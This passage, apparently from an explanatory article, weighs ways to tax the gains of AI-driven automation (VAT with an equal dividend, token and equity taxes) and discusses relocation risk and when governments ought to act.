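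The model is a reason for governments to prepare for a change in the tax base, but not a reason to charge AI companies in particular. Owners of AI shares would pay a general VAT when they spent their gains, and so would the owners of hotels and banks that had replaced their staff. VAT takes a larger share of a poor family's income than a rich one's, so a government that relied on it would need to return some of the money, and an equal dividend is a simple way to do so.

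A related objection is that people already receive their dividend as users, many of whom pay nothing for AI. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that US innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. But his estimate is an average, and the gains and losses fall on different people. Free translation, for example, is a small convenience to most users, while translators lose work to it.

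Companies might also move, as Lee Jae Myung warned in June. The risk is serious for a tax on the profits of a factory or laboratory, which a company can build in another country. A token tax is harder to escape because it depends on where the customer lives, which Irwin and colleagues count as a main advantage. The risk for an equity tax falls between the two. A company cannot avoid a one-time tax on shares by leaving after it has paid, but founders who expect another such tax may register new companies abroad.

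Proponents also disagree about when to act. Anthropic would hold off on special levies on AI until unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the law much earlier, because a state that gets most of its money from AI and little from workers may lose its reason to care what workers want. They compare such a state to oil states that neglect their people. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which tends to support their advice to settle the rules first. Amodei has also argued for early action, according to Fortune, warning billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".
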